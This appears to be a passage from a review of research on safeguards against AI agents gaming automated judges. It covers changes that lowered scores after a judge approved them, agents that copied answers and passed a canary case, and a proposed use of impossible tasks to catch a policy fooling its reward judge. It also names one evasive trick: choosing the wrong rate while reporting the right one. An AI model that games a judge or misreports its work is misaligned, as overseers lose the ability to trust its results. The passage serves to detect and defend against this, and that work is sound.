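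In about fifty rounds, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six had passed the first checks and received the judge's approval but then lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total somewhat overstates the benefit because two rejections came from a limit on examples that nobody had told the optimiser about. It also includes the empty rubric, which the paper earlier says the automatic selection had accepted and a person had caught. Wahi presents the work as a field report, so the count shows how often the safeguards acted but not how much worse the agents would have been without them.

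*SkillCoach* (2026) uses a similar rule for rubrics that change during use. A program accepts a new rubric only if the rubric does no worse on fixed tests and brings a material improvement, such as better evidence for its assessments, rather than just an increase in the judge's confidence.

Wahi's most transferable idea is the canary case, a test that no honest agent can pass. One of the 47 contract cases accidentally required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, and the agents that had copied the answers passed it. Wahi now includes such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

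Developers could do something similar when a judge supplies the rewards, by including some tasks that the agent can't complete, such as booking a room at a hotel that has none left, and leaving these runs out of the training updates. Any of these runs that the judge accepts as a completed booking is a known false success. If the judge accepts a growing share of them during training, the policy is probably learning to fool it, and developers can see this without labelling any runs. The method would miss tricks that work only on tasks the agent can partly complete, like choosing the wrong rate and reporting the right one.
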